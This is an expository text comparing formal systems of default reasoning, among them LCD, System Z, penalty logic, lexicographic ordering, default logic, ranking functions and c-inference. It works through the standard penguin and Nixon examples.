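Benferhat and colleagues built another system, LCD (for "least commitment plus Dempster's rule"), to let penguins inherit legs from birds. In LCD, every rule that a world breaks counts, not only those in the highest layer. Each default has its own infinitesimal remainder, and the set of defaults determines how the remainders compare.

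### How LCD works

LCD treats each default as a separate item of evidence and proceeds as follows:

1. Give each default a → b a simple support function, with mass 1 − e on "not a, or b" and e on Ω. Each default has its own e.
2. Combine all these functions by Dempster's rule.
3. Work out how the remainders must compare for every default to hold in the combined function.
4. Treat two remainders as equal if step 3 does not make either of them larger.
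5. Accept a conclusion if it holds in every combined function whose remainders compare in this way.

Step 3 applies the auto-deduction principle, which requires every input rule to follow from the result. Step 4 applies least commitment. A larger remainder means less support for a rule, so each remainder should be as large as possible.

The plausibility of a single world is easy to calculate. A world that breaks a rule is compatible only with the mass e that the rule leaves on Ω, while a world that obeys the rule is compatible with all of its mass. Since Dempster's rule multiplies masses,

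pl(world) = product of the remainders of the rules it breaks.

A world that breaks no rule has plausibility 1. As before, a → b holds if the most plausible world where a and b are both true is infinitely more plausible than the most plausible world where a is true and b is false.

### The penguin rules

Let e₁ be the remainder of "birds fly", e₂ that of "penguins do not fly", and e₃ that of "penguins are birds". The possible worlds then have these plausibilities:

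| Kind of animal | Rules it breaks | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Flying bird or any non-bird, not a penguin | None | 1 |
| Flightless bird, penguin or not | Birds fly | e₁ |
| Flying penguin that is a bird | Penguins do not fly | e₂ |
| Flightless penguin that is not a bird | Penguins are birds | e₃ |
| Flying penguin that is not a bird | Both penguin rules | e₂e₃ |

Writing x ≫ y for "x is infinitely larger than y", auto-deduction gives one constraint for each rule:

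- Birds fly: 1 ≫ e₁
- Penguins do not fly: max(e₁, e₃) ≫ e₂
- Penguins are birds: max(e₁, e₂) ≫ e₃

For example, the most plausible flightless penguin has plausibility e₁ or e₃, whichever is larger, and the most plausible flying penguin has e₂.

To solve the constraints, suppose that e₂ is at least as large as e₃. Then e₃ cannot be infinitely larger than e₂, so the constraint for "penguins do not fly" requires e₁ ≫ e₂. If e₃ is larger than e₂, the constraint for "penguins are birds" requires e₁ ≫ e₃ in the same way. In both cases e₁ is infinitely larger than the other two. Nothing makes e₂ larger than e₃ or the reverse, so LCD treats them as equal:

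1 ≫ e₁ ≫ e₂ = e₃.

If Tweety is a penguin and a bird, the plausibility that it does not fly is e₁, and the plausibility that it flies is e₂. We conclude from these values that Tweety does not fly, although nobody has declared penguins atypical or said which rule is more specific.

LCD reaches this result with the same calculation that gave 0.66 for ordinary masses, because the belief that Tweety does not fly tends to 1 as e₂ becomes negligible compared with e₁. We also don't need to know the answer in advance to justify making the penguin rule so strong, because the user has stated that penguins do not fly and auto-deduction requires the combined function to satisfy that rule.

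"Penguins are birds" now affects the result, as Pearl said it should. Without this rule, a flightless penguin that is not a bird satisfies all the other rules, so nothing makes e₁ larger than e₂, and we conclude nothing about an animal that is both a penguin and a bird. If we replace the rule with "birds are penguins", the same argument gives e₂ ≫ e₁, and we follow the bird rule.

### Red birds, legs and metal wings

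Red birds fly under LCD for the same reason as in the nested construction: no rule mentions colour.

To find out whether penguins have legs, we add the rule "birds have legs", with mass 1 − e₄ on "not a bird, or has legs". (The 1995 paper prints "not a penguin, or has legs", a slip that leads to the same conclusion.) The only new constraint is 1 ≫ e₄, so LCD treats e₄ as equal to e₁. The most plausible penguin with legs is a flightless bird, with plausibility e₁. A penguin without legs could be a bird that breaks both bird rules, with plausibility e₁e₄, or it could not be a bird at all, with plausibility e₃. Both values are infinitely smaller than e₁, so we conclude that penguins have legs.

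This conclusion depends more on Dempster's rule than on the sizes of the remainders. If we know that a penguin is a bird, the belief that it has legs is exactly 1 − e₄, as for any other bird, even with ordinary masses. The conflict about flying removes the same proportion of the mass that supports legs as of the mass that does not, so rescaling restores both to their original values.

Benferhat and colleagues next replace the rule about legs with "things with metal wings fly", again with remainder e₄. Suppose Tweety is a penguin and a bird and has metal wings. Flying breaks only "penguins do not fly", so its plausibility is e₂. Not flying breaks both "birds fly" and the rule about metal wings, so its plausibility is e₁e₄. We know that e₁ and e₄ are each infinitely larger than e₂, but not how their product compares with e₂, so LCD draws no conclusion about whether Tweety flies.

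System Z concludes that this penguin does not fly, because the penguin rule is in a higher layer than the other two. *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* (Giordano and Gliozzi, 2019) discusses an example of the same form, from Geffner and Pearl, that shows what is wrong with this. If the only rules are "penguins do not fly" and "things with metal wings fly", System Z draws no conclusion. Adding "birds fly" and "penguins are birds" gives another reason to expect the penguin to fly, but it also moves the penguin rule to a higher layer, so System Z now concludes that the penguin does not fly. Giordano and Gliozzi call this way of settling the conflict "not really justified", although their own system uses the same layers and settles it the same way. LCD draws no conclusion in either case.

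A super-penguin, the flying kind of penguin that Smets and Hsia imagined, leads to a similar comparison with a definite answer. We add "super-penguins are penguins", with remainder e₅, and "super-penguins fly", with remainder e₆. If a super-penguin is a penguin and a bird, flying has plausibility e₂ and not flying has e₁e₆. Auto-deduction requires e₂ ≫ e₁e₆, because otherwise the two new rules could not both hold. The super-penguin therefore flies. LCD settles this conflict but not the one about metal wings, because no rule relates metal wings to penguins.

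Benferhat and colleagues also compare LCD with System Z⁺, Goldszmidt and Pearl's extension of System Z to defaults of different strengths. System Z⁺ handles metal wings correctly but can still block inheritance. In Benferhat and colleagues' example, "legless birds" are birds that generally have no legs. We want to conclude that legless birds fly and that penguins have legs. LCD gives both conclusions, while System Z⁺ gives only one, and which one depends on how it ranks the rules.

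### No largest infinitesimal

Least commitment requires each remainder to be as large as possible, but no infinitesimal is the largest. The next table shows what this means for the metal-winged penguin, using powers of a single infinitesimal e:

| e₁ and e₄ | e₂ and e₃ | e₁e₄ | More plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| e⁴ | e⁷ | e⁸ | It flies |
| e² | e⁵ | e⁴ | It does not fly |
| e² | e³ | e⁴ | It flies |

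Every row satisfies the constraints, and each is less committed than the row above it because no remainder is smaller and at least two are larger. We could continue the table forever, and the answer would change each time. LCD avoids this by using least commitment only to decide which remainders are equal, then accepting only conclusions that hold under every permitted function. The table also contradicts the 1995 paper's lemma that all these functions put the worlds in the same order.

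*c-Core closure and syntax splitting for conditional belief bases* (Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2026) gives each rule a whole-number penalty and ranks each world by the total penalty of the rules it breaks. This is equivalent to writing every remainder as a power of e, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The penguin rules produce the same constraints as in LCD, and the smallest whole-number penalties that satisfy them are 1 for "birds fly" and 2 for each penguin rule.

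But there may be several smallest solutions, because lowering one penalty can force another to rise. For some sets of rules, these solutions support different conclusions. Wilhelm and colleagues obtain a unique solution by making the constraints stricter. In their simplified constraints, a rule's penalty must exceed the lowest total penalty of any world that confirms the rule. The original constraints allowed a lower penalty if the worlds that break the rule also had to break others.

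Exact penalties also resolve some conflicts that LCD leaves unresolved. For the metal-winged penguin, the penalty is 2 for flying and 1 + 1 for not flying, so we draw no conclusion. If the penguin also has a jet pack, and things with jet packs generally fly, the penalty for not flying rises to 3 and we conclude that it flies. Under LCD, we would still conclude nothing, since e₂ could be smaller than the product of the three remainders on the other side.

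### Repeated and redundant rules

The requirement about repeated rules is harder for LCD to meet, because Dempster's rule counts each copy as new evidence. Suppose a set of defaults contains two copies of "Quakers are pacifists", with remainders q₁ and q₂, and one copy of "Republicans are not pacifists", with remainder r. Any world that breaks one copy of the Quaker rule also breaks the other, so the constraints contain only the product:

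1 ≫ q₁q₂ and 1 ≫ r.

The algorithm of Benferhat and colleagues treats the product q₁q₂ as a single quantity and sets it equal to r. If Nixon is a pacifist, he breaks the Republican rule, with plausibility r. If he is not, he breaks both copies of the Quaker rule, with plausibility q₁q₂. These plausibilities are equal, so LCD supports neither conclusion, as required. In ordinary numbers, this is like giving each copy of the Quaker rule a mass of 0.9, so that their combined mass is 0.99, the same as the Republican rule's.

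However, we could also apply least commitment to the separate remainders and set q₁ = q₂ = r. Being a non-pacifist would then have plausibility r², and we would conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. The principle of making each remainder as large as possible does not determine which option to choose. LCD gives the desired answer here because of how its algorithm handles products.

The algorithm works less well when the repetition is not exact. Suppose the two rules are "Quakers are pacifists" and "adult Quakers are pacifists". An adult Quaker who is not a pacifist breaks both rules, with plausibility q₁q₂, but a Quaker child who is not a pacifist breaks only the first, with plausibility q₁. Followed step by step, the 1995 algorithm again sets q₁q₂ = r and makes q₁ infinitely larger than r. If we know only that someone is a Quaker and a Republican, the plausibility that they are a pacifist is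 r, and the plausibility that they are not is q₁, because they might be a child. LCD therefore concludes that they are not a pacifist, although the added rule supported pacifism. Setting all three remainders equal would avoid this, but LCD would then conclude that every adult who is both a Quaker and a Republican is a pacifist.

Wilhelm and colleagues avoid exact repetition by assuming that no two rules in a set are equivalent. They find other kinds of redundancy hard to define. For example, a set might contain "a → c", "(a and b) → c" and "(a and not b) → c". Either the general rule or the two specific ones would be enough. The general rule is easier to keep if we later find that c fails when a and b are both true, while the specific rules contain more detail. Which rules are redundant therefore depends on what the rules are for.

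### Rational monotony

LCD satisfies all of System P but, unlike System Z, does not satisfy rational monotony, which requires us to keep a conclusion when we learn something we had not ruled out.

The metal-winged penguin shows how LCD can violate this. We include "birds have legs" as well, with remainder e₅. LCD concludes that the penguin has legs, whether or not it flies. Now we learn that it either flies or has no legs. LCD had not ruled this out, because it drew no conclusion about flying. There are now two main possibilities:

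- The penguin flies and has legs, with plausibility e₂.
- It does not fly and has no legs, with plausibility e₁e₄e₅.

The constraints do not determine which is larger, so LCD withdraws the conclusion that the penguin has legs. Rational monotony would require us to keep it.

Withdrawing the conclusion that the penguin has legs seems reasonable. If we do not know whether the penguin flies, learning that it either flies or has no legs gives us a reason to doubt that it has legs. The example therefore counts more against requiring rational monotony than against LCD.

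In 1995, Benferhat and colleagues noted that LCD fails rational monotony despite its good behaviour, and said they were looking for other rules to characterise the system. The longer journal version, Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (2000), defends this failure on the grounds, as Giordano and Gliozzi report, that rational monotony "does not necessarily apply to all situations". It also shows that epsilon-belief functions can represent more of the existing systems, including Geffner's conditional entailment and possibilistic logic, and repeats the 1995 claims about how LCD handles specificity, irrelevant facts, inheritance, ambiguity and repeated rules.

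Giordano and Gliozzi accept that LCD handles these problems correctly, and they single out its treatment of ambiguity. They also explain why LCD is hard to compare with later systems. Many of these start from the layers of System Z and add further conclusions, but LCD can order the rules differently. LCD and their own system each reach some conclusions that the other does not.

### Distinct sources

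Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence, so LCD assumes that each default comes from a separate source. This is surprising because Smets, one of LCD's designers, had argued in work with Hsia that the rules about birds and penguins are not distinct. The assumption does not harm the conclusion about flying in the limit, because the unwanted support for flying tends to 0 as e₂/e₁ tends to 0.

With ordinary masses, the assumption changes what the numbers mean. If "birds fly" has a mass of 0.9 and we want a belief of 0.95 that a penguin, given that it is a bird, does not fly, the penguin rule needs a mass of about 0.995. The remaining 0.005 has to be small compared with 0.1, the plausibility of any flightless bird, because a typical penguin is already an exception to the bird rule. It does not measure the proportion of penguins that fly.

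It is also hard to interpret such a remainder as the unreliability of a source. e₁ and e₂ are equal before the rule "penguins are birds" is added, but afterwards e₂ is infinitely smaller. If e₂ measured our distrust of the source of "penguins do not fly", learning that penguins are birds should not make that source infinitely more reliable. Shafer's method assesses a source's reliability without considering what other sources report, whereas LCD derives it from the whole set of rules.

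Benferhat and colleagues suggest an extension for sources that supply several rules, which builds one nested belief function for each source and uses Dempster's rule only to combine different sources. This would better meet the requirement that the evidence be distinct. But if a single field guide supplied all the rules about birds and penguins, the extension would reduce to System Z, and we could not conclude that penguins have legs. LCD reaches that conclusion only by treating each rule in the guide as a separate source.

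Treating the rules as independent also gives LCD too much inheritance in some cases. Suppose we replace "birds have legs" with "birds have strong forelimb muscles". The formulas stay the same, so it follows in LCD that penguins have these muscles by default. Koons argued that penguins should not inherit this property, because it is related to flying. The rules don't encode the fact that an exception to the flying rule is likely to be an exception to the muscle rule. Benferhat and colleagues planned to study versions without the independence assumption, partly because LCD lets two different rules for a conclusion outweigh one against it.

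### Derived sizes and chosen sizes

Under auto-deduction with the product formula, anyone who accepts the three penguin rules must make e₁ infinitely larger than e₂ and e₃. Two people with the same rules will obtain the same order without estimating how often birds fly or deciding which class is more specific.

Least commitment adds equalities that the rules do not require, and the standard examples work without them. If we drop step 4 and accept only what holds for all infinitesimal remainders that satisfy the constraints, penguins still do not fly, red birds still fly, and penguins still have legs. We still conclude nothing about Nixon, even with the Quaker rule entered twice, because nothing determines how q₁q₂ compares with r. The version with "adult Quakers" also works. Wilhelm and colleagues' skeptical c-inference is closely related. It accepts only what holds under every set of penalties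 that satisfies their constraints. It lets penguins inherit beaks from birds, and like LCD it violates rational monotony.

Step 4 matters for less familiar questions. In an example from Wilhelm and colleagues, the rules include "birds have beaks", and we learn that something is a bird or a penguin, flies, and has no beak. We want to know whether it is a bird. An ordinary bird without a beak breaks only the beak rule, while a flying penguin that is not a bird breaks both penguin rules. If we treat the beak rule as equal in strength to "birds fly", it is far more plausible that the animal is a bird. Without that equality, the beak rule could be so strong that the beakless bird is as implausible as the flying penguin, and we could not conclude that the animal is a bird.

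Treating the two rules as equally strong is a poor choice here, because many kinds of bird cannot fly, while a bird without a beak would be very unusual. LCD treats the rules as equal only because they do not conflict with each other, and that is not evidence of how many exceptions each one has. However, LCD makes this choice uniformly, so the conclusions do not depend on who assigns the numbers.

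The principle of maximum entropy supports a similar choice from probability theory. It selects the probability function that is spread most evenly over the possible worlds while satisfying the defaults. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl applied it to defaults in 1990. Wilhelm and colleagues show that it leads to the same kind of minimal penalties as theirs if each rule can fail without any other rule failing. The penguin rules meet this condition, so maximum entropy gives "birds fly" a penalty of 1 and the penguin rules a penalty of 2. It too gives the beak rule a penalty of 1, because the defaults contain no information about how rare beakless birds are.

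## What follows if the relative sizes are chosen in another way?

LCD derives the relative sizes of the remainders from the rules. Benferhat and colleagues show that three other ways of choosing these sizes, with the rest of the construction unchanged, reproduce three older systems of default reasoning. Wilson had earlier shown that letting the remainders shrink at every possible relative rate leads to Reiter's default logic.

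These systems disagree about an example in which Quakers are pacifists, ecologists are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Nixon is all three. Let q, g and r be the remainders of the Quaker, ecologist and Republican rules. The plausibility that Nixon is a pacifist is r, because he would then break only the Republican rule. The plausibility that he is not is qg, because he would then break the other two. Nothing in the rules makes one remainder larger than another, so LCD treats all three as equal. r is then infinitely larger than qg, so LCD concludes that Nixon is a pacifist. With ordinary masses of 0.9 for each rule, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.91 that he is a pacifist and 0.08 that he is not.

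### Remainders as penalties

Penalty logic, which Pinkas introduced in 1991, assigns a penalty for breaking each formula. A world's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the formulas it breaks. Among the worlds that fit the facts, we take those with the lowest total penalty and accept whatever is true in all of them. If the formulas are constraints on a timetable, for example, the world with the lowest total penalty is the best timetable.

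Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex (1994), in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, show that these costs are plausibilities on a logarithmic scale. They give a formula with penalty c the simple support function

m(formula) = 1 − exp(−c), and m(Ω) = exp(−c).

A world that obeys the formula has plausibility 1 under this function, and a world that breaks it has plausibility exp(−c). Dempster's rule, without its rescaling step, multiplies the plausibilities of single worlds. For a world w, we therefore get

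pl(w) = product of exp(−c) over the formulas that w breaks = exp(−cost(w)),

so cost(w) = −ln pl(w). This holds exactly for ordinary masses as well as in the limit. Rescaling would lower every cost by the same amount, so it would not change which worlds are cheapest.

| Mass of the rule | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.95 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |
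| 1 | Infinite |

The logarithm helps explain why Dempster's rule is so sensitive to masses near 1. Raising a mass from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.30 to the penalty, as much as introducing a new rule with a mass of 0.9, while the same increase from 0.5 to 0.509 adds only 0.02. If a formula appears twice, its penalties are added together.

The equation applies only to single worlds. Suppose "birds fly" and "birds have legs" each have a mass of 0.9, and take the claim that a certain bird either cannot fly or has no legs. The most plausible world where this is true breaks one rule and has plausibility 0.1. But the claim itself has plausibility 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, because it can be true in more than one way. The difference no longer matters when the remainders are infinitesimal, because the two values become e and 2e − e², which are of the same order.

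Penalty logic also accepts conclusions that a program requiring a high belief would reject. Suppose the rule that birds fly has a mass of 0.9 and the rule that penguins do not fly has a mass of 0.95. For a penguin, flying then has a penalty of 3.00 and not flying has a penalty of 2.30. Under penalty logic, the penguin does not fly, although Dempster's rule gives this a belief of only 0.66. The conclusion would be the same with masses of 0.9 and 0.901. Someone who reads the penalties as logarithms of ordinary masses therefore still has to justify very small differences between those masses.

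### When penalties follow the layers

Benferhat and colleagues obtain penalty logic with infinitesimals by starting from the layers of System Z. Using a single infinitesimal e, they give each rule in the first layer the remainder e, each rule in the second layer e², and so on. The penalty of a rule is then the number of its layer. All three rules about Nixon are in the first layer, so the penalty is 1 if he is a pacifist and 2 if he is not. Penalty logic therefore gives the same conclusion as LCD, that he is a pacifist.

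Benferhat and colleagues state that this version supports everything that System P does. But it can fail to support its own rules. Suppose we have three separate rules, that birds generally fly, that they generally sing and that they generally nest in trees. Two more rules are that penguins are generally birds and that penguins generally do none of these three things. Each bird rule has a penalty of 1, and each penguin rule has a penalty of 2. A penguin that is a bird and does none of the three things breaks all three bird rules, for a total penalty of 3. One that does all three breaks only the last penguin rule, for a penalty of 2. We would therefore conclude that the penguin flies, sings and nests in trees.

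The lexicographic approach, which several researchers proposed in the early 1990s, avoids this by making each remainder infinitely smaller than the product of all the remainders in the layers below. Rules in the same layer have equal remainders. To compare two worlds, we count the rules each one breaks in the highest layer. If the numbers are equal, we move down a layer and count again. Doing none of the three things breaks no rule in the second layer, so we conclude that the penguin does none of them. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses the same ordering to decide which worlds are most normal.

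Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe penalties as compensatory, because the penalties for breaking enough minor rules can add up to more than the penalty for breaking a major one. Under the lexicographic approach, no number of rules in a lower layer can outweigh a single rule in a higher one. This would be hard to achieve with ordinary masses. If the first layer contained ten rules, each with a mass of 0.9, the remainder of a rule in the second layer would have to be much smaller than 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A number that small could not describe how often penguins fly or how reliable a field guide is.

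The lexicographic approach still counts the rules broken within a layer. Nixon breaks one rule if he is a pacifist and two if he is not, so we again conclude that he is a pacifist. Entering the Quaker rule twice would have the same effect, even without the ecologist rule.

### Incomparable remainders

In *Preferred Subtheories*, Brewka (1989) generalised Poole's system by sorting the hypotheses into layers of reliability. We take as many hypotheses as consistency allows from the most reliable layer, then add as many as we can from the next, and so on. Several results may be possible, and a skeptical reasoner accepts only what follows from all of them. Boutilier (1992) used Brewka's idea to extend Pearl's system.

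In terms of belief functions, the layers are as far apart as in the lexicographic approach, but remainders within a layer are incomparable. One world is more plausible than another only if, in the highest layer where they break different rules, the rules it breaks are a proper subset of those the other breaks. If Nixon is a pacifist, he breaks the Republican rule, and if he is not, he breaks the other two. Neither set contains the other, so we conclude nothing about whether he is a pacifist. Adding a second copy of the Quaker rule doesn't change this, because still neither set contains the other.

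Penguins still inherit legs, because a flightless penguin without legs breaks all the rules that one with legs does, plus "birds have legs". We can therefore avoid inheritance blocking without counting how many rules are broken.

### Every possible rate

Wilson lets the masses tend to 1 at any relative rates and, for each choice of rates, looks at the claims whose belief tends to 1. If belief in every other claim tends to 0, these claims form what Wilson calls a B-extension. For normal defaults, where the claim that has to be consistent is also the conclusion, B-extensions are exactly the extensions of Reiter's default logic. These extensions are the sets of conclusions that a credulous reasoner could adopt.

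A rule is available when its hidden condition holds. As the masses tend to 1, the weight of a combination of available rules approaches the product of the remainders of the missing rules. Rescaling removes any combination that leads to a contradiction. Suppose S is a consistent set of rules that becomes contradictory if we add any other rule. If we make the remainders of the rules in S shrink much faster than the others, every other consistent combination becomes negligible, because it lacks at least one rule in S. Belief in everything that follows from S therefore tends to 1. If we could add another rule to S consistently, the larger set would always have far more weight, so S could not dominate however fast its remainders shrank.

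The three rules about Nixon give two such sets, one with the Quaker and ecologist rules and one with only the Republican rule. The Quaker and ecologist rules dominate if r is infinitely larger than qg, as when all the remainders are equal. The Republican rule dominates if r is infinitely smaller than qg, for example if q and g are both e and r is e³. Default logic therefore has one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he is not, so a skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether he is one.

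Wilson represents non-normal defaults by adding a symbol for each one, and the limits are then the "modified extensions" that Łukaszewicz defined in 1984. Unlike Reiter's extensions, these exist for every set of defaults.

If the rates are chosen freely, the more specific rule may not win. Given a penguin, which is also a bird, letting the bird rule's remainder shrink faster gives an extension in which it flies. LCD excludes this choice because "penguins do not fly" would no longer hold. Wilson excludes it by changing the independence assumption. The penguin rule keeps its original probability of applying, whatever other rules we add, and the bird rule can apply only when the penguin rule does not. With masses of 0.95 for the penguin rule and 0.9 for the bird rule, belief that the penguin does not fly is 0.95, belief that it flies is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and 0.005 stays uncommitted. Only one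 extension remains in the limit, but someone has to specify which rule takes priority.

Wilson also suggests combining defaults with rules whose strengths we know. We first find the extensions of the defaults, which need no numbers, then use the known strengths to calculate beliefs within each extension. Suppose "pacifists refuse military service" has a known strength of 0.8. The belief that Nixon would refuse is 0.8 in the pacifist extension and 0 in the other, so we report a range from 0 to 0.8.

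The next table compares the systems on three examples. In the third example, "penguins do not fly" conflicts with both "birds fly" and "things with metal wings fly".

| System | Quaker, ecologist and Republican | Quaker rule entered twice, no ecologist rule | Penguin with metal wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD | Pacifist | Nothing | Nothing |
| Penalty logic by layers | Pacifist | Pacifist | Nothing |
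| Lexicographic approach | Pacifist | Pacifist | Does not fly |
| Preferred subtheories | Nothing | Nothing | Does not fly |
| Default logic | Two extensions | Two extensions | Two extensions |

### Should two reasons outweigh one?

Benferhat and colleagues acknowledge that LCD's conclusion about the ecologist may be disappointing, since the example could be seen as ambiguous. They attribute the conclusion to the assumption that the defaults come from independent sources, which makes two sources for a claim a stronger reason than one. Similarly, if two independent witnesses contradict a third, and all three are equally reliable, we should side with the two.

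We can't tell from the rules about Nixon that these conditions hold. Suppose there are 1,000 Quakers, of whom 900 are pacifists, and the ecologists are the same 1,000 people. Both rules are true of 90% of the people they describe, but learning that a Quaker is an ecologist doesn't make it any more likely that he is a pacifist. The conclusion that a Quaker ecologist is a pacifist should have strength 0.9, but Dempster's rule would combine the two rules into 0.99. LCD gives no weight to an exact copy of the Quaker rule, but it can't detect that a rule about ecologists describes the same people.

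The strengths may also differ. If the Quaker and ecologist rules each have a remainder of 0.1 and the Republican rule has a remainder of 0.001, the Republican rule is stronger than the other two together. If we know only the rules, it is safer to draw no conclusion.

Counting broken rules makes more sense when breaking a rule does harm. A timetable that breaks two constraints inconveniences more people than one that breaks a single equally important constraint, even if the constraints did not come from independent sources. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues compare adding penalties to utilitarianism and call priority layers more egalitarian. The right approach for a default therefore depends partly on whether its weight measures evidence or harm.

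### Ranking functions

In the 1980s, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a theory of belief that also adds weights. A ranking function gives each world a rank, a whole number that measures how strongly we disbelieve it, and at least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. We believe a claim if its negation has a rank above 0, and that rank is the strength of our belief.

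Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, expresses Spohn's theory with a rule of combination much like Dempster's. The rule adds the ranks that two functions give to each world, then subtracts the lowest total from every total so that some world has rank 0. If a rank of n is written as eⁿ, this amounts to multiplying plausibilities and rescaling them.

Shenoy gives a rank of 1 to Republicans who are pacifists and 2 to Quakers who are not, then considers a stranger:

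1. Before we learn anything about the stranger, we have no belief about whether they are a pacifist.
2. We come to believe, with strength 3, that they are a Republican. We now believe with strength 1 that they are not a pacifist.
3. We come to believe, also with strength 3, that they are a Quaker. We now believe with strength 1 that they are a pacifist.

The conclusion changes, because it depends on the Quaker rule having the larger weight, which Shenoy chose for the example. As a side effect, the two rules also make us believe with strength 1 that the stranger is not both a Quaker and a Republican, before we learn anything about them, since anyone who is both must break a rule. The usual encoding with belief functions has the same effect. If each rule has a mass of 0.9, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.81 that a stranger is not both.

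Shenoy points out two differences between ranking functions and Dempster-Shafer belief functions. Under Dempster's rule, no later evidence can reduce a belief of 1, whereas with a ranking function we can believe a claim fully and still give it up. We can also always subtract a piece of evidence from a ranking function, which Shenoy says is not true of belief functions. Ginsberg needed this kind of subtraction when a program had to withdraw one rule's contribution and keep the others.

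Ranking functions also require distinct evidence, because combining a function with itself doubles the strength of every belief. Shenoy attributes most of Pearl's counterintuitive examples to a lack of independence, which would distort ranks too. People may also find ranks hard to supply. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) notes that ranking theory can be hard to understand and apply, and that many people find degrees of belief more natural than degrees of disbelief. It treats the comparison between the two as an empirical question.

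### Penalties that must satisfy the rules

A c-representation is a ranking function built from penalties like those of Wilhelm and colleagues. Unlike arbitrary penalties, these must make every default hold. As Komo and Beierle (2020), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*, explain, the penalty of a → b must be greater than

(the lowest cost of other broken rules where a and b hold) − (the lowest cost of other broken rules where a holds and b does not).

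This is LCD's principle of auto-deduction on a logarithmic scale, and it repairs the singing penguin example. If each bird rule has a penalty of 1, a penguin that does none of the three things has a total penalty of 3, so the constraints force each of the two penguin rules to have a penalty of at least 4. A penguin that does all three things then has a higher total penalty than one that does none.

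Researchers have also used penalties to answer questions from inconsistent databases. *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics* (Leisegang, Casini and Meyer, 2025) compares c-representations with one such method, which adds a rule's weight to a world's penalty for every individual that breaks the rule. If "birds fly" has weight 1, a world with three flightless birds has a penalty of 3. The paper proves that for any c-representation, some set of database weights puts the worlds in the same order. The reverse holds only under certain conditions, because arbitrary weights need not satisfy the defaults. Adding a penalty for each bird is like running Shafer and Tversky's machine separately for each one. With belief functions, three flightless birds would have plausibility e³, which again assumes that exceptions are independent.

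### Using all admissible penalties

Wilhelm and colleagues select a set of penalties that gives each of the three rules about Nixon a penalty of 1, which leads to the conclusion that he is a pacifist. Skeptical c-inference uses every admissible set and yields no conclusion, because the penalties for these rules only have to be positive, and the Republican penalty may therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the other two.

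This caution does not bring back inheritance blocking. Suppose we add "birds have wings" to the penguin rules. The rule about wings shares only the concept "bird" with the rules about penguins and flying, so once we know that Tweety is a bird, learning that it is a penguin should not affect our conclusion about wings. Beierle, Spiegel and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Splittings of Belief Bases and Nonmonotonic Inference with c-Representations*, prove that c-inference has this property whenever we can divide the rules in this way and neither part can force an exception to a rule in the other. System P and System Z do not have it. Spiegel, Haldimann and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Applicability of Conditional Syntax Splitting*, extend the method to more sets of rules.

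Other work extends c-inference to rules without exceptions. The usual definition requires every world to have a finite rank, so even a penguin that is not a bird counts as possible. Haldimann, Beierle and Kern-Isberner (2023) developed a version for sets of rules that make some worlds impossible, and *Inductive inference from weakly consistent belief bases* defines the corresponding c-representations. An infinite penalty plays the same role as a mass of 1 in a belief function.

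Considering every set of penalties takes a lot of computation. Komo and Beierle report that, with n rules, we may need to consider penalties as large as 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is over 500,000 for 20 rules. The number of worlds also doubles with every new basic statement. *Safely Decomposing Conditional Belief Bases Into c-LEG Networks* (Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of worlds each ranking function must cover by dividing the rules into overlapping groups and building a function for each group. With 31 basic statements, a single ranking function covers about 2.1 billion worlds. If the statements form a chain of six groups of six, with each group sharing one statement with the next, the local functions need 6 × 64 = 384 entries in total.

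Komo and Beierle's own solution, System W, requires no search for penalties. It orders worlds as the preferred subtheories approach does, by comparing the sets of rules the worlds break in the layers of System Z. System W therefore also has a belief-function interpretation, with incomparable remainders in each layer.

Komo and Beierle prove that System W supports every conclusion of both System Z and skeptical c-inference, and some that neither supports. It draws no conclusion about Nixon the ecologist, and it lets penguins inherit wings. But it also keeps System Z's conclusion that a penguin with metal wings does not fly. Skeptical c-inference leaves that question open, since the penguin rule's penalty may be larger or smaller than the other two penalties combined.
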